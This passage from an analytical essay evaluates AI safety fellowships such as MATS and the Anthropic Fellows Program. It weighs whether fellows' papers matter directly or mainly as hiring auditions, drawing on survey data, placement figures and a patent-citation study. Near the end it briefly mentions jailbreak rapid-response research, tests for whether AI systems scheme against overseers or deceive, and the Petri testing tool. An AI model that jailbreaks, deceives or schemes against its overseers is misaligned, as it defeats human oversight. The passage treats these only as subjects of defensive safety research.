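The example assumes that mentors rarely endorse unsuitable people. Nobody has published the data needed to check this, which would have to include how well fellows later did in their jobs. But an analysis dated May 10, 2026 compares mentors' ratings of MATS fellows with several other measures.

The analysis has no named author and is not on MATS's main website. MATS or someone working for it almost certainly produced it, because it uses applications, mentor evaluations and survey answers from MATS's internal records and was meant to improve selection for MATS's autumn 2026 cohort. A remark that one data problem was "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI assistant did some of the work. The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables, which are safer to rely on. For example, application data explain less than 25 percent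 of the variation in mentors' ratings according to one summary, but 34 percent for one cohort and 26 percent for another according to the table beside it.

MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares mentors' ratings with reviewers' scores for the research plans fellows write during the program. This is the closest the analysis comes to having a stranger judge a fellow's paper. The comparison uses a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same people. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

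| Cohort | Fellows with a plan score and a mentor rating | Correlation of plan score with mentor rating | Correlation of plan score with having published after the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 86 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The correlation between the two measures is 0.11, so an employer who relied on fellows' plans would choose mostly different fellows from one who relied on mentors' ratings. Of the 24 or so fellows in the top quarter for their plans in summer 2025, only about seven would also be in the top quarter of mentors' ratings, compared with six if the two measures were unrelated.

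MATS notes that the agreement weakened from one cohort to the next. This may be chance, because correlations in groups of this size are typically off by about 0.1 in either direction, so 0.23 and 0.06 could easily reflect the same underlying relationship. MATS offers three explanations for the weak agreement in general. The reviewers may have been grading something that mentors don't rate, such as how far a project would reduce risks from AI. The samples may be too small to show a real relationship. Or the plans and ratings may measure different parts of the quality of a fellow's work.

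The plans could also be a poor substitute for papers. A fellow can write a vague plan and then run excellent experiments, and a stranger might judge the finished paper much better than the plan. The correlations don't show that the mentors were right, either. The plan scores did no better at predicting who would publish later, but publishing is only one way to succeed, and the winter 2025–26 fellows had hardly had time to publish.

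The coding test mentioned earlier, which predicted admission but not mentors' ratings, gives a similar result. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives figures for three cohorts. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70 to 78 percent of the time. Reviewers could see the scores, which probably accounts for some of this. Among those admitted, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

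That may underrate the test, because of what statisticians call restricted range. When a program admits only people with high scores, their scores differ little, and other factors determine who does best. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants. If the program admits only the top tenth by that score, the correlation among those admitted falls to about 0.23, although the score is just as useful for telling strong applicants from weak ones.

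Selection can even make a useful score look harmful. MATS admits someone with a poor coding score only if something else about them is impressive, so the weakest coders among the fellows may be unusually strong in other ways. Consistent with this explanation, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to MATS's mission in all three cohorts, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14.

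MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* notes that the correlation between the composite and scores on a take-home test would probably be higher in the whole pool, because the 87 applicants who completed the test covered a restricted range. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* considers the same problem for a student fellowship whose admission scores did not predict much. The organizers accepted that restricted range might have been a problem in fall 2018, when they interviewed 37 people for about 15 places, but thought it mattered less in the spring rounds, when they admitted most applicants. A reader replied that even the full set of applicants might have been too alike for the scores to separate them.

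Employers who recruit from fellowships choose among people whom a program has already selected, most of whom produced some research there. A paper might therefore distinguish alumni from the average applicant quite well but help little in choosing between two alumni.

A different problem with mentors' ratings is that the four scores mostly rise and fall together, as described earlier. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examines these ratings, which cover skill in the research area, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

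MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences every specific judgment about them. A mentor who is impressed by a fellow's experiments might also overrate the fellow's knowledge of AI safety. But some fellows may really be better at all four. Independent ratings from a second person who worked with the same fellows could help separate the two explanations. If the second person's rating of a fellow's knowledge was closer to the mentor's rating of knowledge than to the mentor's other ratings, the mentor was probably noticing something specific.

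The structured evaluations that employers asked for could contain separate scores for taste, speed, communication and independence that all reflect one overall opinion. The scores also cluster. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports an average rating between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts, with 25 to 35 percent of fellows rated 8 or above. An employer learns almost nothing from a 7 if the mentor gives everyone a 7, which may be why employers want to know the mentor as well as the score.

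MATS has also studied references, but only those submitted with applications. According to MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows in one cohort who had a referee from a safety organization later got an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. Knowing that someone had such a referee did not improve predictions that already used the reviewers' scores. This is a weak test of whether employers are right to trust references, because it ignores what the referees wrote.

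Some of MATS's data suggest that a track record of papers can tell an employer something about the person. Part C describes reviewers' scores for an applicant's existing publication record as a consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later publications. But this evidence covers research done before the fellowship, usually with different supervisors. The evidence on mentors' ratings is also thin. Only two of the cohorts with ratings had scores for publication record, and MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found no feature that was a strong predictor in every cohort.

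### What alumni credit

Alumni emphasize skills more than employers do. But in the 2024 MATS survey, where 49 percent chose skills and 38 percent chose legible career capital, the difference may be only a few people. The hiring question concerned alumni who had gotten past a first interview, roughly 39 of the 72 respondents. If only they answered it, about 19 chose skills and 15 chose career capital.

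The counts were even closer in the 2025 survey, with 32 mentions of increased skill and 30 of a stronger résumé. Another 13 answers credited one-to-one support from MATS staff. MATS's written summary ranks skill below connections and résumés, contrary to its own table, and the overview of the whole analysis repeats the mistake.

The table is still compatible with the audition model. A stronger résumé and a mentor's reference both help an employer judge a candidate, and alumni named the two a total of 51 times. But some people gave more than one answer, so the 51 answers could have come from many fewer people. The survey also asked how MATS had affected alumni in general, not how they got their jobs, so someone who named connections might have been thinking of a co-author.

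Alumni talk more about skills and employers more about references, which is unsurprising given what each group can observe. Alumni remember what they learned, but they are not well placed to know why an employer chose them because they weren't present when the hiring team discussed their references. Employers know which evidence persuaded them, but they usually met the candidate too late to know how much the fellowship had improved them. Both accounts could be right, since a fellow might learn a great deal and the employer might find out about it from the mentor.

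### Fellowships that employers run themselves

A fellowship is most clearly an audition when the employer runs it. The Anthropic Fellows Program is the largest such fellowship for which the employer publishes figures. In a job listing with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic tells applicants that "strong performance during the program" may indicate that they would fit in at the company, but doesn't guarantee an offer.

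Anthropic now reports that over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company full-time and over 65 percent have published work from the program. The January listing has higher figures, with over 40 percent receiving a full-time offer and over 80 percent producing papers. The listing attributes these figures to "previous cohorts", while Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* attributes the 80 percent to the first cohort alone. Anthropic had planned for only 10 to 15 people in that cohort. In a group of 15, one more or fewer paper changes the rate by almost seven percentage points.

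The program has not necessarily become less successful. Someone who turned down an offer counts toward the 40 percent but not the 35 percent. A fellow who has finished a paper but not yet released it may count as having produced one but not as having published one. The newer publication rate may also include fellows who are still in the program, since Anthropic limits only the hiring rate to past cohorts.

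Even the lower hiring rate is high for such a selective employer, and it fits the audition model well. But some of these fellows might have been hired without the program. Anthropic's selection process includes reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, much like an ordinary hiring process, so anyone who passes may already be close to the standard for a job. The fellows also spend four months learning how Anthropic's researchers work, which could make them more useful to Anthropic than to other employers.

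Over four months, Anthropic spends about $65,000 on each fellow's stipend, at $3,850 a week, and $60,000 on computing, at around $15,000 a month. If 35 percent of fellows join the company, that comes to roughly $360,000 per recruit before counting mentors' time. Kidd has estimated that even a junior software engineer at a frontier lab may earn around $350,000 a year, and a company that expects to pay that much could reasonably spend one year's salary on choosing well. But a four-week hiring test would cost only about $30,000 per person. Anthropic's choice of a longer program aimed at public research suggests that it also values the findings or the training, or that it thinks four weeks is too short to judge a researcher.

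The two rates also don't show whether a paper helps a fellow get an offer. If exactly 80 of 100 fellows produced papers and 40 got offers, at least 40 fellows with papers got no offer, so a paper did not guarantee one. At least 20 of the offers went to fellows with papers, but the other 20 could have gone to the 20 fellows without papers. In the newer figures, 65 published and 35 joined, so it is arithmetically possible that none of those who joined had published.

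If Anthropic reported offer rates separately for fellows with and without a paper, readers could better judge whether finished papers influence its hiring. If the rates were similar, the paper probably wasn't what persuaded the company. A much higher rate for fellows with papers would be harder to interpret, because strong researchers are more likely both to finish a paper and to impress the people they work with.

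## What the pattern of destinations shows

All three models can explain why an alumnus works at a safety organization. Fellows also go on to live on grants, start doctorates, found organizations, enter second fellowships or take ordinary AI jobs, and these destinations are sometimes better evidence for distinguishing the models. For example, an independent researcher has not necessarily impressed any employer, and a team that builds more powerful AI systems may have little use for the safety findings of a fellow it hires.

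### Jobs and independent research

In MATS's 2024 survey, 49 percent of respondents (35 people) were working or interning in alignment, and 29 percent (21 people) were doing alignment research independently. Only the first group could count as successful auditions, and some of them may not have gone through a hiring process. About 39 respondents had gotten past a first interview since MATS, and 64 percent of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If that rate held for all 39, about 25 people took jobs this way. The other ten or so may have founded organizations, counted a doctorate as work, or joined a mentor's team without a formal interview. That last route would fit the audition model especially well, since the mentor would have relied on what they had already seen.

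The 21 independent researchers are harder to fit into the model. Some alumni seem to want independence. One had about ten project ideas to pursue alone and hoped others would build on the results. But another had spent years applying for "any AI safety positions that work with my constraints" and found short-term grants too stressful. In the same survey, 39 percent said job recommendations would help them, so many were probably still looking for a job.

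Defenders of the audition model could fairly say that some independent researchers have to impress a grantmaker instead of an employer. For the spring 2024 extension, MATS required fellows to secure their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). But if winning a grant counts as passing an audition, so does almost any way of staying in the field, and the destinations can no longer be evidence against the model. It is better to limit the model to employers and accept that, for over a quarter of respondents, the research had not led to a job, or not yet.

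The early job market may also explain some of this. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the summer of 2022 to work on safety and very few got jobs. The 2024 survey includes fellows from that summer, who could have auditioned convincingly when hardly anyone was hiring.

### The spring 2024 extension

MATS's follow-up of the spring 2024 extension is more detailed than its larger survey. About 75 percent of the 36 fellows published their research as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS also reports that 57 percent published a peer-reviewed paper, but its summary applies that figure only to fellows who had published something, which would make it 43 percent of the cohort.

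Eighteen fellows described their situation about five months after the extension ended:

| Destination | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| Doctorate | 22% | 4 |
| Job at an established organization | about 17% | 3 |
| No job | 17% | 3 |
| Building skills in industry, outside safety | 6% | 1 |
| Co-founded a safety organization | not given | 1 |

The last row assumes that the fellow who co-founded Decode Research was among the 18. MATS's summary lists only 6 percent, or one person, at a technical safety organization. Both figures could be right if the other two joined other kinds of organizations.

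Eleven of the 18 worked full-time on AI safety, a placement rate of 61 percent, but at most three of them (17 percent of the 18) can have been hired by an established organization. The rest must have been independent researchers, doctoral students or the founder.

Publishing was also much more common than getting a job. If the 18 published at the same rate as the whole cohort, 13 or 14 of them had a publication, and at least ten of those did not have a job at an established organization. A publication was not enough to get most fellows hired within five months, though it may have helped the few who were.

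The doctorates are ambiguous evidence. A professor who takes on a student may judge the student's research much as an employer would, but MATS counts both starting and continuing a doctorate as success. Someone who returned to a program they had already started didn't need to impress anyone new.

MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did, although most had hoped to join one and several tried and failed. One fellow did join a frontier lab, but in a technical job outside safety, and at least one who had aimed for a lab had no work. MATS could check few plans against outcomes, because only 16 fellows had described their plans at the end of the extension and some of them may not have answered the follow-up.

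Many fellows worried about the labs' requirement of three to five years' experience in software or machine learning engineering. If the labs enforced it, nothing a fellow could do in four months, including writing a good paper, would have helped much. This suggests that some fellows failed to get these jobs for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their research.

MATS fellows can get into frontier labs. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, and Anthropic now hires over a third of the fellows from its own program. In autumn 2025, MATS wrote that more than 200 alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on safety or security at organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. A few months later, MATS counted 446 fellows, 98 of them from summer 2025 alone, so at most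 about 350 can have graduated before 2025. At least 57 percent of those earlier graduates were therefore working on safety or security, compared with the 49 percent of survey respondents who had alignment jobs or internships in 2024.

That increase is encouraging, but MATS doesn't say how many of the 200 are at frontier labs. Its 2025 survey can't supply the number either, because of the apparent coding error described earlier.

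### Founders

MATS also told applicants in autumn 2025 that 10 percent of its pre-2025 alumni had co-founded safety or security start-ups that were still active. That is at most about 35 people, and fewer start-ups if some of them founded one together. Two programs can take credit for the same organization. In 2024 an alumnus told MATS about having founded PRISM Eval, and Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, lists what appears to be the same organization among those its own fellows founded.

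Founders need colleagues and money rather than an employer's approval. Marius Hobbhahn's account of Apollo Research is mostly about colleagues. He credits MATS with letting the future founders get to know one another, and "see their research progress", before they committed to anything. According to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, his published work as a fellow was on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, while Apollo is better known for testing whether AI systems scheme against their overseers.

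This resembles an audition in which fellows judge one another. Each person's research was evidence of what working with them would be like, and it could be useful in that way even if nobody else used the results. The benefits may be much larger than those of an ordinary job placement. Apollo Research evaluates models for frontier AI companies. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It had raised money from investors to build products that monitor AI coding agents. If MATS made Apollo possible, recording the outcome only as "founder" greatly understates what the program did.

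Timaeus came about differently. Jesse Hoogland was a fellow in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, where he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* describes how he then helped organize two conferences, which led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. The agenda is to look for abrupt changes during training that might reveal how a network acquires its internal structure.

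The original idea came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In 2023 Murfet, Hoogland and two others asked for money on Manifund, a site where donors can fund individual projects. Under "track record", they listed a conference with roughly 140 participants online and 40 in person, over 30 hours of recorded lectures, a series of posts and Murfet's academic papers. They did not mention any paper Hoogland had written at MATS.

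They got a $142,000 grant. *Announcing Timaeus*, the organization's 2023 launch post, names four people who led it, including Hubinger, who had been Hoogland's mentor, and Kidd, who ran MATS. Two of the four had been able to watch Hoogland during the fellowship or hear directly from someone who had. This looks a lot like an audition for funders, but Hubinger and Kidd may also have wanted the research itself. Hubinger became an adviser to Timaeus, which suggests he had some interest in the agenda.

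The application also shows how much accounts of a counterfactual can depend on the audience. The founders told donors that the agenda "would not exist without us", whereas Hoogland told MATS that something like it would probably have emerged anyway. Both statements could be true, since "us" included Murfet, but applicants for money have an obvious reason to choose the stronger one.

Kidd thinks that founders of nonprofits like Apollo and Timaeus succeed partly because they have references from top researchers and credible results. He also told Haimes that the way to win funders' confidence is much less clear for founders than for researchers. Apollo and Timaeus fit his description, since the fellowship introduced their founders to people who could judge them, but neither organization seems to depend on a particular finding from the fellowship.

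New organizations also create jobs for other people. Timaeus had already finished a round of hiring research assistants when it announced its founding, and Pivotal now lists it among the places where Pivotal alumni work.

### Second fellowships

In Christopher Clay's LinkedIn data, 72 of the 647 fellows (11.1 percent) took another fellowship after the one he was studying. The rate was 20.2 percent for ERA and 6.9 percent for MATS. MATS fellows were more likely to have already done another fellowship (15.1 percent, compared with 9.5 percent at ERA). Clay concluded that ERA may act as a feeder for other programs, even though it is about as competitive as most of them.

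A second fellowship could be a sign of success or failure. If an ERA fellow's project persuades a MATS mentor to take them on, the audition worked, although it led to another fellowship and not a job. But some people do a second fellowship because they can't find a job. Fellows on the spring 2024 extension wondered whether joining MATS again was their "best, realistic option", and one alumnus worried that having done MATS once might reduce their chances of getting in again.

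Clay thought that so many repeat fellowships might be inefficient. A reader replied that changing careers may simply take some people three months and others six. The reader's explanation is closer to the training model, since it implies that fellows still have something to learn from a second fellowship. Destinations can't show whether it is right, but the work fellows do in the second program might. If they work on harder problems with less help, they are probably still learning. If the work is much the same and only the mentor or host is better known, they are more likely to be looking for a better audition.

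A fellowship's host matters especially when it is an employer. Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship among its alumni's destinations, and Anthropic can hire those alumni itself, whereas Pivotal can recommend them.

Extensions may also explain part of the difference between MATS and ERA. MATS told applicants for autumn 2026 that over 80 percent of fellows receive an extension, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. A fellow with that much extra support has less need for a second program. Clay's 6.9 percent counts only moves to other fellowships, so it doesn't include a MATS fellow who extends their fellowship by nine months.

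### Work on AI capabilities

A fellow can also impress an employer and get a job that makes AI more powerful without making it safer. The counts given earlier were low, with roughly 4.5 percent of Clay's sample and three people from MATS's 2024 survey, two of whom replied late. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve safety, which shows that people use this category loosely.

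MATS's later figure is less favorable. Someone writing on its behalf in an online discussion said that its long-term career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job, compared with 35 to one in the 2024 survey, excluding independent researchers, and about 18 to one in Clay's estimates. If 80 percent of alumni work in safety, a ratio of eight to one means that another 10 percent work on capabilities, or half of everyone who isn't in safety. The later figure is probably closer to the truth for MATS, since people who have moved into capabilities work are less likely to answer a survey about alignment, and MATS has no obvious reason to exaggerate their number.

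Alumni who move into capabilities work fit the audition and training models better than the direct-influence model. A pretraining team is more likely to hire someone for their skill at research or engineering than for a result about, say, how to detect deception. The fellowship may have revealed or improved that skill, though the fellow's résumé may already have shown it.

But it also makes the audition less valuable to a funder who cares about safety. If the main benefit of fellowship research is better hiring, some of that benefit goes to teams the funder would not want to help, and the better the audition works for those teams, the more harm it might do.

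The person at MATS who gave the 8:1 ratio answers that one additional safety researcher makes up for perhaps 100 additional capabilities researchers, or at least 10, because so few people work on safety. Another person at MATS illustrated the point with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

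The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the ratio is what matters. In the same example, the number of people making AI more powerful also rises by 5 percent. Someone who thinks safety research mainly needs more time could reasonably see this as a loss. A third participant argued that some alignment work also speeds up capabilities, by making today's models more useful without solving the problems of much more powerful ones. If so, counting everyone on a safety team as a gain for safety is too simple.

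There is a similar dispute about founders. Kidd's 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that the field should encourage many more people to start organizations. A commenter replied that young founders would by default end up selling labs "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments (simulated tasks on which AI models practice), and that this would probably make things worse. Kidd said he knew of only two such companies from the AI safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. By his count, the outcome the commenter predicted seems uncommon so far, though a single successful company could matter more than many small nonprofits.

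### Whether the job waits for the paper

MATS's 2025 survey seems to show that fellows get jobs before they publish. Of the 33 respondents from summer 2025, MATS lists 32 at a safety organization, but only 12 reported a publication, so at least 20 were at a safety organization without a reported publication. If these were ordinary jobs, they would be strong evidence that employers don't require a publication before hiring.

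Most of them probably weren't, because these respondents were still fellows or had only just finished the main program. MATS's *Summer 2025* dates the closing symposium to August 22, and extensions usually begin about two weeks later. The 18 respondents on the extension had probably been in it for less than a month when the survey's quarter ended in late September.

The other 15 respondents are recorded as having done only the main program, but some were probably about to start an extension. MATS said that 75 of the 98 fellows were continuing, which leaves 23 who weren't. If all 15 came from those 23, about two-thirds of the people who were leaving answered the survey, compared with only a quarter of those who stayed. That would be odd for a survey answered mostly by engaged alumni.

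Fellows also hadn't had time to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the number of fellows from each cohort with at least one publication by May 2026:

| Cohort | Main program only | Stayed for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
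| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2025–26 | 12 of 87 (14%) | none listed |

By then, 57 of the 96 fellows from summer 2025 (59 percent) had published, compared with 36 percent of survey respondents about eight months earlier. The two groups aren't identical, but the survey's low publication rate was clearly due in large part to timing. Fellows who stay for an extension also publish more often, perhaps because they have more time and perhaps because MATS extends the more promising projects.

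The older cohorts in the survey are a fairer test because their fellows had left the program. Among the 11 respondents who did only the main program in summer 2024, all 11 were at a safety organization and seven had published, so at least four were there without a publication. The same calculation for the 53 respondents from summer 2023 through the main program of winter 2024–25 gives at least 11 people, or about a fifth. Some fellows therefore probably get safety jobs without publishing, but the number is uncertain. MATS treated blank answers as "no", so some of the people counted as unpublished may have published, and its count of people at safety organizations is also doubtful.

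Better records would need several dates for each fellow. Suppose a fellow shows results to their mentor in April, posts a preprint on June 1, gets an offer on June 20, starts work in September and presents the paper at a conference in December. The paper came before the job if the record uses the preprint date, but after it if the record uses the conference date. If the offer came from the mentor's organization, neither date matters much, because someone there had known about the results since April.

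Programs should record when the employer first saw the work, when it became public, and when the fellow applied, got an offer and started. An offer made before the employer had seen any results could not be a response to them. If offers from mentors' organizations usually came before the preprint, and offers from employers who didn't know the fellow usually came after it, that would support the view that those employers rely on papers and mentors don't need to.

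Job application dates would also help separate the effect of a fellow's paper from that of training. Suppose that fellows send 200 applications to employers with no connection to them in the month before their preprints appear, and 200 similar ones in the month after. If 20 of the earlier applications and 36 of the later ones lead to interviews, the interview rate rises from 10 to 18 percent. Fellows don't become much better researchers in a month, so most of the increase would probably come from the paper rather than training. The comparison could understate the paper's effect if employers find the preprint while still considering earlier applications, or overstate it if fellows save their best applications until the paper is out. MATS already links fellows' applications to the program with their later publications, so it would mainly have to add the dates of their job applications, interviews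 and offers.

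## How to tell a paper's direct influence from its career value

Premise 4 of the audition model is that few people use fellows' findings. Even carefully dated job records can't show whether this is true. An evaluator has to find out what readers did with the work and whether they would have done the same without it.

A paper has direct influence if someone other than its authors acts differently because of its finding, method or tool. For example, a team might start running a fellow's test before each release, or a researcher might read about a failed experiment and drop a plan to spend three months on the same idea, although nobody else may hear of it. Reading a paper, admiring it or giving it a prize doesn't count if the reader then carries on as before. A paper's career value is what it does for its author's prospects, mainly by helping an employer decide whom to hire.

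### Five checks on a claimed use

An evaluator can test a claim of direct influence as follows:

1. Name the use. "Shaped the field" is too vague to check, while "a government institute runs its sabotage tests on this software" is specific enough.
2. Find a document in which the user describes the use. Fellows, mentors and programs all gain from claiming influence, so their own accounts are weaker evidence. Good places to look are government evaluations, public code and system cards, which are the reports that companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks.
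3. Check whether the use began before or after the user hired one of the authors.
4. Look for a user that hired none of the authors.
5. Ask whether the mentor's team would have done the work without the fellow.

A fellow's contribution is often to make a tool available sooner. If a team would have built the same tool eight months later, the fellow contributed eight months of access to it, plus anything the fellow did better than the team would have. An earlier internal version of the tool is a good sign that the team would have built it anyway.

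These checks will miss some influence. Companies rarely publish the details of their safeguards, and an official who rewrites a policy draft after reading a fellow's memo may not record why. So although passing the checks is good evidence that people used a paper, failing them is only weak evidence that nobody did.

### Hired or not, used or not

For any fellowship paper, an employer either hires the author afterwards or doesn't, and other people either use the work or don't. This gives four combinations:

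| | Other people use the work | Nobody else uses the work |
|---|---|---|
| **An employer hires the author** | Direct influence and perhaps career value, in unknown proportions | What the audition model predicts, though the training model allows it too |
| **No employer hires the author** | The clearest evidence of direct influence | Neither kind of value, though the fellow may have learned a lot |

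In the audition model's typical case, the author is hired and the paper goes unused, but the employer may have relied on the mentor's reference or on admission to the program and never opened the paper. Cases where the author isn't hired but other people use the work are much harder to explain with this model. For example, a fellow might return to a doctorate in mathematics while several safety teams run the fellow's code.

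It also matters whether the employer is the one using the work. If OpenAI hires the researcher who built a testing tool and a government institute uses the tool, the paper belongs in the top left of the table, but the institute's use doesn't depend on OpenAI's hire. An evaluator should record both the employer and the user, and treat the case as ambiguous mainly when they are the same.

Counting the papers in each box would help less than one might expect. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 50 have authors who get hired, and other people use ten of those 50 and five of the rest. That makes 50 papers with hired authors and only 15 that other people used. But a single use could be worth more than many hires, and many of the hired authors might have found jobs anyway.

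In the same example, 10 of the 15 used papers (67 percent) have authors whom employers hire, compared with 40 of the 85 unused papers (47 percent). Employers may prefer people whose work has proved useful. Companies may also use more of the work of people they have already hired, and strong researchers may be more likely both to get jobs and to have their work used. The dates of the hire and the first use can help separate these explanations.

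### When a method arrives with its author

The most difficult cases are when a company both hires a fellow and adopts the fellow's method. Suppose a fellow publishes a new way of testing models for deception in May, a company hires the fellow in August, and by December it runs the test on all its models. The program can report both a placement and an influential paper. But the company might have ignored the paper without the fellow there to explain it, and it might have hired the fellow because it wanted the test.

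It helps to put numbers on what would have happened otherwise. Say the test is worth 10 units to the company if it adopts it, and the chance of adoption is as follows:

| | Chance that the company adopts the test | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No paper and no hire | 10% | 1 |
| Paper, but no hire | 30% | 3 |
| Hire after an equally good project on another subject | 10% | 1 |
| Paper and hire | 80% | 8 |

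Together, the paper and the hire add 7 units. The paper alone would have added only 2, and the hire alone would have added nothing to the company's testing, so the other 5 units need both. A program might credit its research with 7 units because the test would hardly exist without the paper, and its placement with 5 because the company would probably have ignored the paper without the author. It would then be counting 5 units twice and claiming 12 in total.

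There is no single correct way to divide the shared 5 units, but they don't support the audition model. On that model, the research matters because it reveals a good researcher, so a good paper on another subject would have done the same. Here, the company would have missed most of the benefit if the paper had been on another subject, because the hire is valuable for bringing in the method. A placement record doesn't distinguish this hire from any other.

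Economists have measured how much firms use the ideas of the people they hire, though in patents and not in AI safety. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, started with patents from 1981 to 1990 that had a single inventor who later moved to another firm. They counted how often the new employer's patents cited each of these before and after the move. They then paired each one with a patent from the same year and technical field whose inventor had stayed put, and counted how often the same employer cited that. This gave them 3,976 pairs, with the following average rates:

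| Citations by the hiring firm, per patent per year | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Matched patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

The matched patents show how much the firm's interest in the field was growing anyway. Subtracting their change from the change for the recruits' patents, a method economists call difference-in-differences, leaves 0.0246 extra citations a year. After allowing for fixed differences between patents and for trends over time, Singh and Agrawal put the effect at 0.0283, or 202 percent of the starting rate. Their journal version (2011) reports 219 percent.

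Hiring someone therefore roughly triples a firm's use of that person's earlier ideas, but from a very low level. Even after the move, a firm cited only about one in 25 of its recruits' old patents in a given year. If fellowship research were similar, most fellows' methods would go unused even by the companies that hired them, and a few would account for nearly all the benefit.

Singh and Agrawal also looked at who made the citations, using 2,543 more strictly matched pairs. The matching was based partly on how often the hiring firm had cited each patent before the move. Citations in this group rose by 0.0296 a year. Of that increase, about 46 percent came from the recruits themselves, building on their own work, and another 22 percent from people who had shared a patent with them. Only 32 percent came from anyone else in the firm.

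For at least eight years after the move, recruits accounted for more than a third of their new employer's citations to their old patents. Singh and Agrawal had expected this share to fall quickly as colleagues learned the ideas, but it fell only slightly.

The definition of direct influence used here excludes the recruits' own citations and counts the other 54 percent. So hiring spreads ideas to other people, but often no further than the recruit's close colleagues. When the company that hired a fellow uses the fellow's method, an evaluator should ask who is running it. If the fellow has moved to another project and the team still uses the method, it no longer depends on the fellow.

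Before the move, firms were already citing their future recruits' patents almost three times as often as the matched patents. They tended to hire people whose ideas they already used or were close to using, and in such cases influence comes before the job. After the move, firms cited the recruits' patents more than six times as often as the others, and someone who looked only at those years might wrongly attribute the whole difference to hiring.

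Singh and Agrawal acknowledge limits to the study. Firms choose whom to hire, so a firm might have both recruited an expert and started citing that expert's patents because it was about to enter a new field. They therefore prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas. The study also misses inventors who never filed another patent after moving.

Fellowship research differs from patented inventions in ways that could change the result in either direction. Anyone can read a fellow's paper and run the code without a license, so a company has less need to hire the author. But a paper seldom includes everything its author knows, such as which variations failed, and a company may need to hire the author to get that knowledge.

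MATS learned from its interviews that frontier labs usually separate the researchers who explore safety methods from the engineers who build them into products. The engineers must make sure that a new safeguard doesn't make the model worse at coding or at following instructions. So if a fellow's method ends up in a product, people other than the author have probably tested it and decided to keep it. That is better evidence of influence than the author's own later experiments.

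### Six fellowship outputs

Anthropic and MATS both advertise research by their fellows, and six of these outputs show how the checks work. They are highlights, so they are probably much more useful than a typical fellow's paper.

Anthropic calls the jailbreak work in *Rapid Response* a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards. In that paper, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers adapt quickly to each new kind of jailbreak after seeing a few examples, instead of looking for a defense that resists every attack. With one example of each kind, their best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions by a factor of more than 15.

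In the user's own document, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic cites the paper and describes the research as "an important part of why we believe rapid remediation is feasible". Rapid remediation means fixing weaknesses soon after someone finds them. It is one of seven requirements Anthropic lists for the safeguards, and rapid response is the only measure it lists for meeting that requirement. But Anthropic calls a different defense, the filters that check a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, "central" to the protections, and it describes rapid response mostly as something it will do when people discover new attacks. The document is therefore good evidence that the paper affected Anthropic's plans, but weaker evidence of how much the method has done since.

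This case does less well on the other checks. Alwin Peng, the first author, was already at Anthropic when the paper came out in November 2024, six months before Anthropic described its use of the method. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic was the paper's last author and the first author of Anthropic's paper on the central filters, so his team was already working on the same problem and would probably have developed something similar in time. Anthropic credits the method to one of its own fellows, but the paper predates the first cohort of Anthropic's fellowship, and Peng and colleagues note that the work started during MATS.

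Fellows developed **Petri**, an open-source tool that tests how AI models behave in simulated situations. One model simulates the users and software that the tested model interacts with, and another scores the conversation for behavior such as deception. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the work was part of both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program.

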